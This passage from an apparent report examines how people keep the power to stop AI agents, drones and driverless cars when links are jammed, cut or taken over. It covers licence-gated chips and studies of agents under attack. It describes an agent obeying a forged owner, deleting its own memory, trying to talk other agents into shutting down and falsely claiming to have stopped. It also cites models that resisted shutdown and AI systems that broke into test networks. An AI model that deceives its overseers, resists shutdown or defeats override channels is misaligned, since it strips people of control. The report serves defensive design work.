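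The reply holds when staff moved the software themselves and know where every copy is. It is weaker when software relocates the agent automatically at night, or when the agent has obtained accounts that its operators don't know about. Besides valid credentials, staff also need a way to reach the machines. Facebook's engineers were authorised to control their data centres but still had to drive to them, and Rogers' staff had authority over routers they couldn't reach.

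Operators can reduce the conflict by making a stop order apply to the whole service instead of one server. Before starting a new copy, the relocation software could check a stop record stored in several distant regions. It also needs a default for when it can't read the record. Refusing to start would let an attacker prevent recovery by blocking access to the record, while starting anyway would let a stopped agent return. For an agent that buys chemicals, refusing is better, since a person can place an urgent order by phone. For software that keeps a hospital's electricity on, the operator might choose to start anyway.

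The water company could also ask the model's developer to refuse all requests from the company's account. No copy of the agent's program could then get new decisions from that model, wherever the copy was running. A large model is harder to move than the program because it needs specialised chips. Justin Copie, whose firm is an AWS partner, told Haranas that people underestimate how scarce the capacity to run AI models is.

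This makes the developer a useful place to send a stop order, provided the engineer can reach someone there and prove their own identity. The order would not work if the company had set up the program to switch to another developer's model whenever the first one stopped answering. Some companies do this to guard against outages, and they would need to include every alternative developer in their plan for stopping the agent.

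## Field observation of drones and driverless cars that lost contact

Unlike a rented server, a drone or a driverless car may be moving fast when it loses contact. Contact fails often enough that makers have to program a response in advance. Many of these machines also use AI to interpret camera images and choose a path.

### Five responses to silence

A machine that loses contact with its operator can stop, hold its position, return to a set place, continue its task or destroy itself. Each response is risky if the link fails by accident, and most give an advantage to an enemy who cuts the link on purpose.

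| Response | Danger after an accidental loss | What an enemy gains by cutting the link |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The machine blocks a road or lies in another machine's path | It halts at a moment the enemy chose |
| Hold (hover or circle, waiting for contact) | It runs out of fuel or battery | It wastes its time in the air |
| Return | It may misjudge its position or hit something on the way | It leaves the area |
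| Continue | Nobody can correct a mistake | The operator can't call it off, but the task goes on |
| Destroy itself | Debris may hurt people, and the records are lost | Every cut costs the operator a machine |

In September 2009, operators lost control of a US Reaper drone on a combat mission over Afghanistan. It kept flying towards the border, and a crewed Air Force aircraft shot it down. In August 2010, a Fire Scout, the US Navy's unmanned helicopter, lost contact over Maryland and flew about 23 miles towards the restricted airspace around Washington before operators recovered it. The Navy blamed a software fault that had kept the helicopter from following its lost-contact procedure. Such a fault stays hidden while the link works, much like the disabled safety system at the Saudi plant.

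Stopping has its own risks at sea. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a Navy drone boat stalled during a test off California and another ran into it.

Designers often combine these responses. A consumer drone may hover briefly in case the signal returns, then fly home, and land wherever it is if the battery runs low. The water company's agent could likewise hold all new orders for ten minutes, then return the pumps to the last approved schedule. A small drone can act unsupervised only until its battery runs out, usually within an hour, but an agent on mains power has no such limit unless its operator sets one, such as a permission that expires.

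### Jamming and onboard guidance in Ukraine

The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers it by radio while watching live video from its camera. A jammer drowns out the steering signal, the video signal or both. Watling and Reynolds, of the British defence institute RUSI, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, and blamed jamming for much of the loss. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025), they estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian first-person-view attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the pilot's skill and the part of the front.

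Some makers responded by connecting the drone to its pilot with a thin optical fibre that unwinds in flight. Radio jamming can't affect the fibre, so the pilot keeps full control, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Other makers added onboard software that steers the drone to a target the pilot has picked on the screen. The software takes over for the last part of the flight, where jamming is often heaviest.

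In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report for the US research institute CSIS, Bondar (2025) wrote that autonomous navigation raised the rate of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%, so a unit would need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are roughly consistent, since a 10–20% success rate means five to ten drones per hit, but they appear to come from people who build or use the drones, not from a controlled trial. They also measure hits, which are a poor guide to whether pilots could override the drones. No comparable figure exists for how often a pilot wanted to call off an attack and couldn't.

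The loss of control can be short. A drone flying at 60 km/h covers its last 500 metres in 30 seconds. If a person has already chosen the target, software that takes over for that half-minute has far less discretion than software that searches an area for its own targets. Jamming threatens human override because it gives makers a reason to start the automatic part of the flight earlier.

### When the satellite network failed

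Ukrainian forces rely heavily on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network. On 24 July 2025 it failed worldwide for about two and a half hours, which SpaceX blamed on its internal software. Reuters reported that Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said the outage had covered the whole front, and that units had flown missions without video feeds and used attack drones for reconnaissance. Many front-line pilots control their drones by direct radio and use Starlink to send video to headquarters. Those pilots could keep flying, but commanders further back could no longer see what they were doing.

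Machines that receive their orders by satellite fared worse. Reuters reported in 2026 that another Starlink outage, in August 2025, had left about two dozen US Navy drone boats drifting off California for almost an hour during a test. The boats shared a link, so a single fault stopped all of them, as it would have in a battle.

A network's owner can also cut contact deliberately. In February 2026, after Russian forces began fitting Starlink terminals to attack drones, SpaceX and the Ukrainian government restricted service in Ukraine to registered terminals. The company could therefore disable an army's equipment remotely, and users of any commercial network should plan for this possibility.

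### US rules for a weapon that loses contact

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets US policy for weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A weapon must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". A weapon that has lost its link can't obtain that input, so it must end the engagement.

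Losing contact doesn't by itself trigger this rule. Suppose a commander authorises a weapon to search a five-kilometre square for enemy radars for 30 minutes, and the link fails after ten. The rule allows the weapon to keep searching and attacking for the remaining 20 minutes, provided it stays within its limits. The permission then expires. Wider limits allow a weapon to do more with nobody watching.

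The Department of Defense's 2012 version had a separate rule on lost communications. If contact was lost, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles could attack only targets that an authorised person had already selected. The 2023 text dropped that rule but kept part of its effect by defining a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets or specific groups of targets chosen by an operator. A weapon that began choosing its own targets when jammed would count as having an autonomous mode, and would normally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The exceptions include some weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

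The directive also describes "operator-supervised" weapons, whose operators must be able to end an attack before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon fails. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure. A supervised weapon therefore needs a way to end an attack after losing the link its supervisor would use. A second link or an automatic cut-off might do, but the directive doesn't require either. It also explicitly allows some risk, since minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets".

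The directive excludes unarmed vehicles, cyber tools and anything that isn't a weapon, so it would not apply to the water company's agent, even if an army ran the agent.

The 2023 wording may no longer be in force. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive by early September. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update to troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the harm if a new version shortened testing or made commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement over the use of force.

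### Losing permissions at once and regaining them slowly

The directive doesn't specify what should happen when contact comes back. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, addressed this in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy. His example is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target. Its data link drops, satellite navigation becomes unreliable and smoke obscures the camera, so its software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then one good position reading arrives, or the link returns for a few seconds. If the software uses the same test to restore permission as it did to withdraw it, the weapon can attack again on very little evidence.

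An enemy could exploit this, because whoever controls the interference also controls when it pauses, and so can influence when the weapon regains permissions. Oktenli notes that intermittent interference can be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate. His rule is that a weapon should lose permissions immediately and recover them slowly. Engineers already build this asymmetry into ordinary equipment. For example, a thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 doesn't keep switching when the room is at 19.

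He divides the work into four parts. Designers first list what must be true before the weapon may take each kind of action, such as navigating, tracking or attacking. They then make each permission harder to regain than to lose. Regaining one may require sustained good readings, agreement between independent sensors or new approval from an operator. They also tie each restored permission to the evidence that justified it, so it lapses if the target track or the software changes before the weapon fires. Finally, testers attack the recovery process and record which permissions the weapon holds at each moment.

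A 2003 accident shows why restoring permissions needs its own check, although it did not involve a lost link. After a US Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet during the invasion of Iraq, the Army kept launchers on standby so that firing would take a deliberate human step. According to an April 2026 paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, a tactical director then ordered launchers back to ready status, meaning only to prepare them. The order also restored permission to fire, and the system fired automatically at what turned out to be another friendly aircraft.

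One objection to Oktenli's rule is that it rewards jamming. If interference removes a weapon's permission to attack, an enemy will jam constantly to protect itself. Oktenli replies that leaving permissions unchanged doesn't defeat the jamming and only lets the weapon attack on bad information. He proposes a degraded mode in which the weapon could still navigate, watch, track a target, relay data or fly to a set area. It could also attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed.

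This answer reduces the reward for jamming but doesn't remove it, because the enemy still gets much of what they wanted if a weapon can watch but not fire. The slow recovery is also a drawback, especially for a short-range defence against many incoming missiles, and Oktenli accepts that different weapons need different rules. His argument is about design, and he reports no field results.

The rule is easier for the water company to follow, because a one-hour delay in buying chemicals would rarely harm the works. The agent could lose its permission to buy chemicals as soon as contact failed, and regain it only after an hour of stable contact and a new approval from the engineer. The engineer should also have to approve any orders queued during the outage, since the reasons for them may no longer apply.

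### More autonomy or a legal minimum

Many military writers think cut communication links are a reason to give machines more freedom. An article on War on the Rocks, a defence commentary website, argues that autonomous weapons are becoming more important as US forces prepare to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. It argues that human judgement belongs at the point where a commander authorises force, before the weapon is launched. Even conventional weapons don't have continuous human oversight after launch.

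This argument is persuasive for a missile that flies for two minutes towards a ship someone has identified. It is less persuasive for a weapon that searches a large area for hours, because the commander's information goes out of date during the search. For example, a fishing fleet may have entered the area since launch.

Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, expect people who must approve thousands of machine recommendations to take shortcuts to keep up, such as approving them in bundles, accepting them without scrutiny or changing the system's settings without permission. If they are right, the pace of decisions can end human control even while every link still works. They quote a user of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, who spent about 20 seconds on each target and saw himself as merely "a stamp of approval".

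Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts much of this evidence but wants to slow the machine down instead, through a law giving an operator at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt. The group bases the figure partly on research into how quickly drivers of automated cars grasp a situation. Drivers understand almost nothing in under three seconds and gain little after about seven. The group calls five seconds a minimum that makes judgement possible but doesn't guarantee it.

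A decision window is little use when no message can reach the operator. The group concedes that cut communications are the best argument for autonomy, but adds that they also leave no human who could stop a mistake. In practice, any such law has to specify whether silence counts as approval. If it does, a jammed weapon still attacks after a five-second delay; otherwise, the enemy can prevent the attack by jamming. The proposal makes human approval the default and leaves exceptions to commanders, so someone would at least have to decide on an exception before the link failed.

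Congress has considered broader requirements. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require ways to intervene in or end an attack, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. The House version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. Manual control also needs a communications link unless the operator is beside the weapon, so this requirement would protect a ship's crew better than it would protect anyone relying on a distant drone.

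### Driverless cars that stopped together

A driverless car that can't continue usually pulls over or stops, and staff at a remote centre can send it guidance. Stopping is nearly always the safe choice for a single car, because other drivers can go round it.

San Francisco had early cases of many driverless cars stopping at once. On 28 June 2022, nearly 60 cars operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, lost contact with a server over about 90 minutes, according to internal messages seen by WIRED. Up to 20 of them blocked streets in the city, including some that stopped on pedestrian crossings. In August 2023, around ten Cruise cars stopped in one neighbourhood, and the company blamed a music festival several kilometres away for overloading the mobile network.

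The largest case in the city began on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation contributed to a blackout affecting about 130,000 electricity customers. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless cars stalled at junctions. Waymo suspended its service that evening. Three days later, the company explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. On the day of the blackout, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but requests came faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

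In this case the link worked, but there were too few people to answer requests. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 1,000 cars each send a request every ten minutes, 100 requests arrive each minute and the queue grows by 60. After ten minutes, a new request would wait 15 minutes. A team large enough for an ordinary day can fail within minutes when one event leaves every car needing help. An engineer supervising 500 AI agents would face the same problem if all of them requested approval during an attack.

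Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. Like the makers of Ukrainian drones, it responded to unreliable access to human help by making its machines less dependent on that help. This should keep traffic moving, but it also means fewer people check the cars' decisions when conditions are worst.

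In a similar incident on 31 March 2026, about 100 driverless taxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan, China, some with passengers inside. Police gave a system failure as the preliminary cause, which leaves open whether the cars had lost contact or received a faulty instruction.

In all these cases, stopping was a fail-safe response for each car, but together the stopped cars obstructed the city's streets. A car can stop safely only if other traffic has room to pass, and 50 stopped cars use up that room. They may also block the ambulances and repair crews needed in a blackout. Fleet designers could set a different default for the group, such as sending cars to side streets or car parks while they still have enough information to drive there.

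### Orders to a whole fleet

California banned Waymo from freeways on 11 November 2026 over nearly the opposite problem. Several cars had entered a stretch of road closed for construction, and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, Fortune reported that month in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Police were trying to give an order that any human driver would have understood, and at least one car didn't act on it.

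The ban was an effective override. The regulator removed one permission, the company applied the change to its whole fleet, and the cars kept carrying passengers on city streets. But this happened in peacetime, over a working command channel and with a company willing to comply.

California also has rules for urgent orders to driverless cars. Since July 2026, a law passed in 2024 has required companies running these cars to keep a dedicated telephone line open for emergency services and to equip each car with a device through which a nearby firefighter or police officer can talk to a remote operator. Under the same law, when officials send a message marking out an emergency area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles also requires companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds.

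These rules address the delays of December 2025, but they depend on working telephones and mobile data. A car that has already lost contact can't receive an order to leave. The two-minute limit also covers only how fast the company passes on the order, and a car stuck behind a fallen power line may take much longer to move. During an attack, the company would also have to authenticate each message, since a false one could empty a district of cars or keep them away from people trying to get out. A switch or handle that lets a firefighter move a stranded car by hand would avoid most of these problems, but it would also make theft easier.

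### What companies and armies publish

Field observation is good evidence that a failure can happen, because it involves real equipment, crowded networks and tired staff, but it is poor evidence of how often the failure happens. The public knows about stalled cars partly because passers-by film them and city officials complain. Waymo's December account gave the number of dark traffic signals its cars had crossed but not the number of cars that got stuck. Fortune reports that, by Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That record is impressive for ordinary driving, but it is almost no evidence of what a fleet would do in a city under attack.

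Armies disclose much less. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to name any weapon that had gone through the directive's review. Written rules are also weak evidence of practice. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by a congressional watchdog, which found that military AI projects, some of them weapons, did not always closely follow the department's guidelines. In Ukraine, both sides have reasons to exaggerate their successes and to hide which kinds of interference work.

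The Senate committee's draft would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in military AI. The records of near misses would be especially useful, because a drone that loses contact and returns safely seldom makes the news. Without those records, nobody outside the armed forces can work out what share of lost links ends in harm.

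## Controlled tests and exercises

Controlled tests can measure how often people try to do something and fail, which accident reports don't show. Most tests relevant to human override cover only one part of it, such as the bored supervisor, the crew restoring power or the agent that receives the order.

### Taking over after a long quiet spell

Supervising a reliable machine is hard because almost nothing happens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this in the 1940s, when radar operators were missing submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. The decline disappeared when volunteers alternated half-hours of work and rest.

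A dependable machine makes people worse at catching its failures. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers steered and managed fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engines, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. Volunteers whose system was equally reliable throughout caught about a third of its failures, while those whose system varied in reliability caught about four-fifths. People did well even with the steady system if watching it was their only task. An AI agent that has run a waterworks smoothly for a year resembles the steady system, and an attack would give the engineer overseeing it plenty of other tasks.

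Most research on the takeover itself comes from driving. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* and found that drivers took control after an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers were slower if they had been holding a phone or tablet, and quicker if the warning was a sound or vibration or if they had already done one takeover in the same experiment. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take over without any emergency, the drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds. In a 2014 simulator study by Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds before they were steering steadily.

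These times do not apply to a waterworks, where an engineer may have an hour to act but has to work out the state of dozens of pumps and tanks. There is probably still a delay between touching the controls and being in control, and it is likely to be much longer there. A company that times its override drills should measure until the crew is running the works properly, which may be long after someone has pressed the button.

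Practice alone doesn't eliminate overreliance on automation. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that overreliance affects experts as well as beginners. Training works better when it includes failures of the automation. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students run a simulated process plant with a program that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The students checked too few readings before accepting its advice, and those who checked least tended to follow it when it was wrong. Students who had seen the program fail during training checked more readings. The water company could do the same by occasionally giving the engineer a bad schedule in a drill.

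Some manual skills fade more than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with various parts of the automation turned off. The pilots' hand flying was mostly intact, even though many said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. A waterworks crew might similarly remember how to open a valve but not know which one to open. A drill in which a supervisor reads out each step would not test the skill most likely to have faded.

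AI may have a similar effect on experts within months. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found growths in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop.

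People may also fail to use a stop control that is in plain sight. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man was caught at the bottom of an escalator. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he later died. Two riders had briefly pulled at him, but nobody pressed the marked stop button. Bystanders are usually more helpful, and Perez cites research in which at least one person intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. The accident suggests that even people willing to help may not think of the button, which is a reason to have every shift at the works practise using its stop control.

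### Restoring a grid while someone attacks it

The most realistic public trials of recovery under cyberattack took place on Plum Island, a US government research site off Long Island. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began the RADICS programme to develop tools for restarting a blacked-out grid while intruders were still active. According to Daily Energy Insider, the programme aimed to restore service within seven days of a major attack.

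DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) describes the design of seven exercises held between 2017 and 2020. Researchers built small working substations and joined them with power lines to form a "crank path", in which one utility starts up by itself and then powers the next. Volunteers from electricity companies tried to get power along the path to a critical building while a skilled team of attackers worked against them.

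The November 2018 exercise lasted a week. According to Defense One (2018), the operators had to route power one substation at a time from the only utility still running, and keep that utility free of malware. Newman (2018) reported in Wired that one attack tripped the breakers in all seven low-voltage substations, and the team had to begin the restart again. Walter Weiss, who ran the programme, told E&E News that he pushed the tools to their limits (*Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test*).

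The quick manual recoveries in Ukraine and Poland included no such restart. A similar setback could occur with AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that if people lift emergency measures against a runaway AI before removing the threat, they are back where they started. The water company shouldn't reconnect its agent just because the pumps are running normally again.

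Two of the tools addressed problems that a human override would also face. Weiss said that attackers can make a grid report false information, such as showing that a substation has power when it doesn't. One team therefore built a sensor that picks up the faint radio signals a controller gives off and compares them with the pattern its normal software produces. Falsifying the controller's reports doesn't automatically falsify those signals. In its first exercise, the sensor was neither rugged nor accurate enough for real-time use, but by the last exercise it was contributing alerts. Other researchers built an isolated emergency network so that the recovery teams could talk without interference from the attackers.

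The inventors operated their own tools in early exercises, but staff from electricity companies and the National Guard operated them in the final one, a five-day trial in October 2020. Weiss considered this the real milestone because he often found that only a tool's developers could use it. A stop procedure for an AI agent needs the same test, since operators such as a night engineer at a waterworks will have to carry it out without the people who wrote it.

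DARPA concluded that the tools could catch threats on a grid, but it was judging its own programme, and its announcement omits how long each restoration took and how often the teams failed. The trials therefore show that operators can restart a small grid during a live attack, but give little indication of how likely they are to succeed. National exercises involve far more people and less equipment. GridEx, which NERC holds every two years, had more than 15,000 participants in 2023, but they responded to a simulated attack and didn't restart real substations.

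### The same attack on two organisations

A more recent US test measured how defenders react outside an organized exercise. CISA's testers used the same methods at the same time against a government services body and a water and wastewater operator, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026). Security staff at one organization caught the first malicious program and disconnected the affected machines in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. Staff at the other missed the real alarms among thousands of false ones, and nobody responded.

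The testers still took over the central system of Windows accounts at both organisations and reached the systems that each had named as its most sensitive. Disconnecting infected machines within minutes did not stop them. At the organisation that missed the attack, they also read the security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed. If the water company's engineer emailed colleagues a plan to stop the agent at midnight, an intruder with similar access to email would know the plan too, and so might a misbehaving agent with access to the mailbox. Staff need an out-of-band channel for planning a stop as well as for ordering it.

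### Rehearsing an AI emergency

Governments have begun to practise for emergencies involving AI, mostly through table-top exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The research institute RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI institute. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing a simulated AI emergency. *Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a workshop in Washington where participants had little time and ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control over AI.

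Ambiguity is the right thing to rehearse, but a tabletop exercise mainly tests the decision to override. A player can announce that the government is switching the system off, and the scenario can move to the next day without anyone finding out whether the order was lawful or whom to call.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI. If the companies involved didn't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. No one has tried out this legal and technical analysis, but it suggests that players in an exercise should have to name the person who will carry out the order to cut power, reach that person by a channel the scenario hasn't destroyed, and show them a legal basis for acting.

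### A forged order that an agent obeyed

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI agents. Each ran on its own rented machine, with an email account, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands and change its own instructions. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with the agents and trying to make them fail. One agent gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who was using its owner's display name.

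The stranger, one of the researchers, first tried the false name in a channel where they had already been talking to the agent, Ash. Ash checked the permanent user number behind the name and refused. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of the earlier suspicion, accepted the name and deleted the files holding its memory and settings. In their summary, Shapira and colleagues also list a system shutdown among the orders Ash obeyed. This is less well documented than the deletion, because the caption to the relevant screenshot describes Ash only as beginning to prepare a shutdown.

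An attack would also put honest staff in the situation where the check failed. If the usual link is down, the real engineer will contact the agent through an unfamiliar channel with no shared history. The agent will obey an impostor there if it trusts display names, and will ignore the engineer if it trusts only its usual channel. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions, but note that this works on only one platform. A digital signature solves more of the problem because it travels with the order over any channel.

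Forged orders can also come from other agents. In another trial, a researcher persuaded Ash to rely on a shared document of rules that the researcher could edit, and later added a rule telling Ash to get other agents to shut down. Ash tried, sending one of them a manipulative email. An operator with many agents should therefore not let one agent's message count as authority to stop another.

The study also shows that an agent's message that it has stopped is poor evidence. Under pressure from a researcher, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, and then answered the next person who wrote to it. It had no way to mute the channel or halt its own program. Other agents reported completing tasks when the machine's state showed they had not. The engineer therefore needs an independent source for the confirming step too, such as the supplier's list of incoming orders.

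One successful impersonation shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model that is no longer among the most capable, and the researchers had given the agents unusually broad powers. When the real owner told Ash to stay on a server it had spent an hour promising to leave, it complied at once. But authenticating an order doesn't guarantee that an agent will obey it, and Gruetzemacher cites tests in which some AI models resisted being shut down.

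### AI models that broke into a hardened network

The strongest recent evidence about attackers comes from AISI, which tests models on simulated company networks. AISI reported that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding three times in ten tries. A later version of the model was also the first to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system, again with three successes in ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Of these targets, the control system is the most similar to a waterworks.

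By December the institute had a much harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) announced that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) puts the median run at $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

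Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive research. The models started with a connection to its network but no passwords, and had to gain administrative control of the research section. Management systems were in a separate section, and administrators used a dedicated workstation. Many companies would protect the controls for an AI agent in the same way.

An override that depends on ordinary administrator accounts can fail in an attack, because anyone who takes over those accounts can cancel a stop order, restart the agent or lock out the engineer. At $168 a run, trying 100 networks would cost under $17,000, so a company can't assume that it is too small to be worth attacking. At least one way of stopping the agent should share no accounts or equipment with the company network. This could be the hand-operated switch at the works or a telephone call to the model's developer with a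 code agreed in advance.

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off the safeguards that limit hacking by the public versions. The network was small, had no cloud services and lacked recent security updates, and a mistake in its setup gave the models a better starting position than intended. Automatic protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. However, Zorz reports that AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

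The most important limitation is the lack of defenders. A run of 15 hours gives an alert team many chances to notice something, and one of the teams in the CISA test disconnected machines within minutes. The result can't show how often the models would beat such a team. The lack of defenders may still resemble wartime conditions, because a security team that has evacuated, lost power or turned its attention to a missile strike isn't watching the network.

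### A test with everything at once

None of these trials combined a capable AI, a damaged command channel and a live adversary, and any published trial that did is not widely known.

| Trial | Capable AI | Damaged command channel | Live adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plum Island exercises | No | Yes | Yes, human attackers |
| CISA's test of two organisations | No | No | Yes, human attackers |
| *Agents of Chaos* | Yes, as the system receiving orders | No | Yes, researchers posing as attackers |
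| Zero Energy | Yes, as the attacker | No | No defenders for the AI to beat |

Combining the separate results doesn't fill the gap, because the failures would affect one another. The Plum Island crews knew that an attack was coming and had no AI agent changing the settings as they worked. The agents in Shapira and colleagues' study had working links to their owner, who could settle a dispute with one message. Laboratory volunteers missed failures when the worst consequence was a low score. A tired engineer might take ten minutes longer to notice a problem, and an intruder might use that time to take over the account needed to send the stop order.

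A water company could run a joint trial without a war or a dangerous model. It could connect its agent to simulated pumps and have testers cut or take over some of the links on a night the engineer doesn't know in advance. Observers would time each step from noticing to confirming, and count the forged stop orders the agent obeyed and the genuine ones it missed.

The trial should run on a network with no outside connection. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI tightened internet access and began monitoring runs in real time before resuming most of its work that autumn.

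## Design studies of AI that stops when contact is lost

Every stop order discussed so far has to reach the agent or the equipment that runs it. Some designers propose AI chips that would stop without an order if contact were lost. Each chip would have an expiring licence built into its hardware and would run only while someone kept renewing it.

### Chips that run on a licence

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, set out the idea largely as a way to enforce US export controls. A security module on each data-centre chip would stop the chip from working unless the module held an up-to-date licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. If smugglers took the chip abroad, the issuer could refuse to renew the licence.

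The designers chose a licence that expires over an "off" command because the chip's owner controls every message that reaches the chip and could block the command. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls such a licence the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. An AI agent that had taken over a data centre's network could likewise block a stop order, but it couldn't produce a valid licence without the issuer's key.

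Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) gives a circuit-level design. Thousands of small circuits called security blocks are spread throughout the chip, and each does a simple job the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data. To get a licence, a block generates a random number and sends it to the licence issuer, probably through the chip's owner. The issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old licence. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its usage allowance. Each operation uses one unit, and the block stops working when the allowance reaches zero.

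An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100 AI chip.

Because this allowance counts work instead of time, it gives a weaker guarantee than a lease. A chip with enough allowance for one day at full speed could run for ten days at a tenth of the speed. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that an owner could also secretly leave chips idle to save up usage. A secure clock on the chip would avoid both problems.

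*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for a chip to either stop completely or keep running at reduced capacity when its licence expires. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a RAND scheme in which the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance.

### What engineers have built

Many of the parts already exist, though companies made them for other purposes. CNAS notes that iPhones use on-chip checks to block unauthorised apps, and that Google uses similar checks to confirm remotely that its data-centre chips have not been compromised. Intel has sold a product that turns on processor features under licence. The H100 has identity keys fused into it at the factory and can prove its configuration to another computer.

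Petrie's security blocks have been designed but not built, although other engineers have published working designs for the signature-checking circuit and the random number generator. Ansari judges that companies could soon build licensing on chips' existing security features, but that making it withstand a government with physical access to the chips still needs research. Off-switches embedded in the chip also need research. Under another proposal, a large training run could not start until several parties had approved it cryptographically. Ansari rates this as speculative because no prototype exists.

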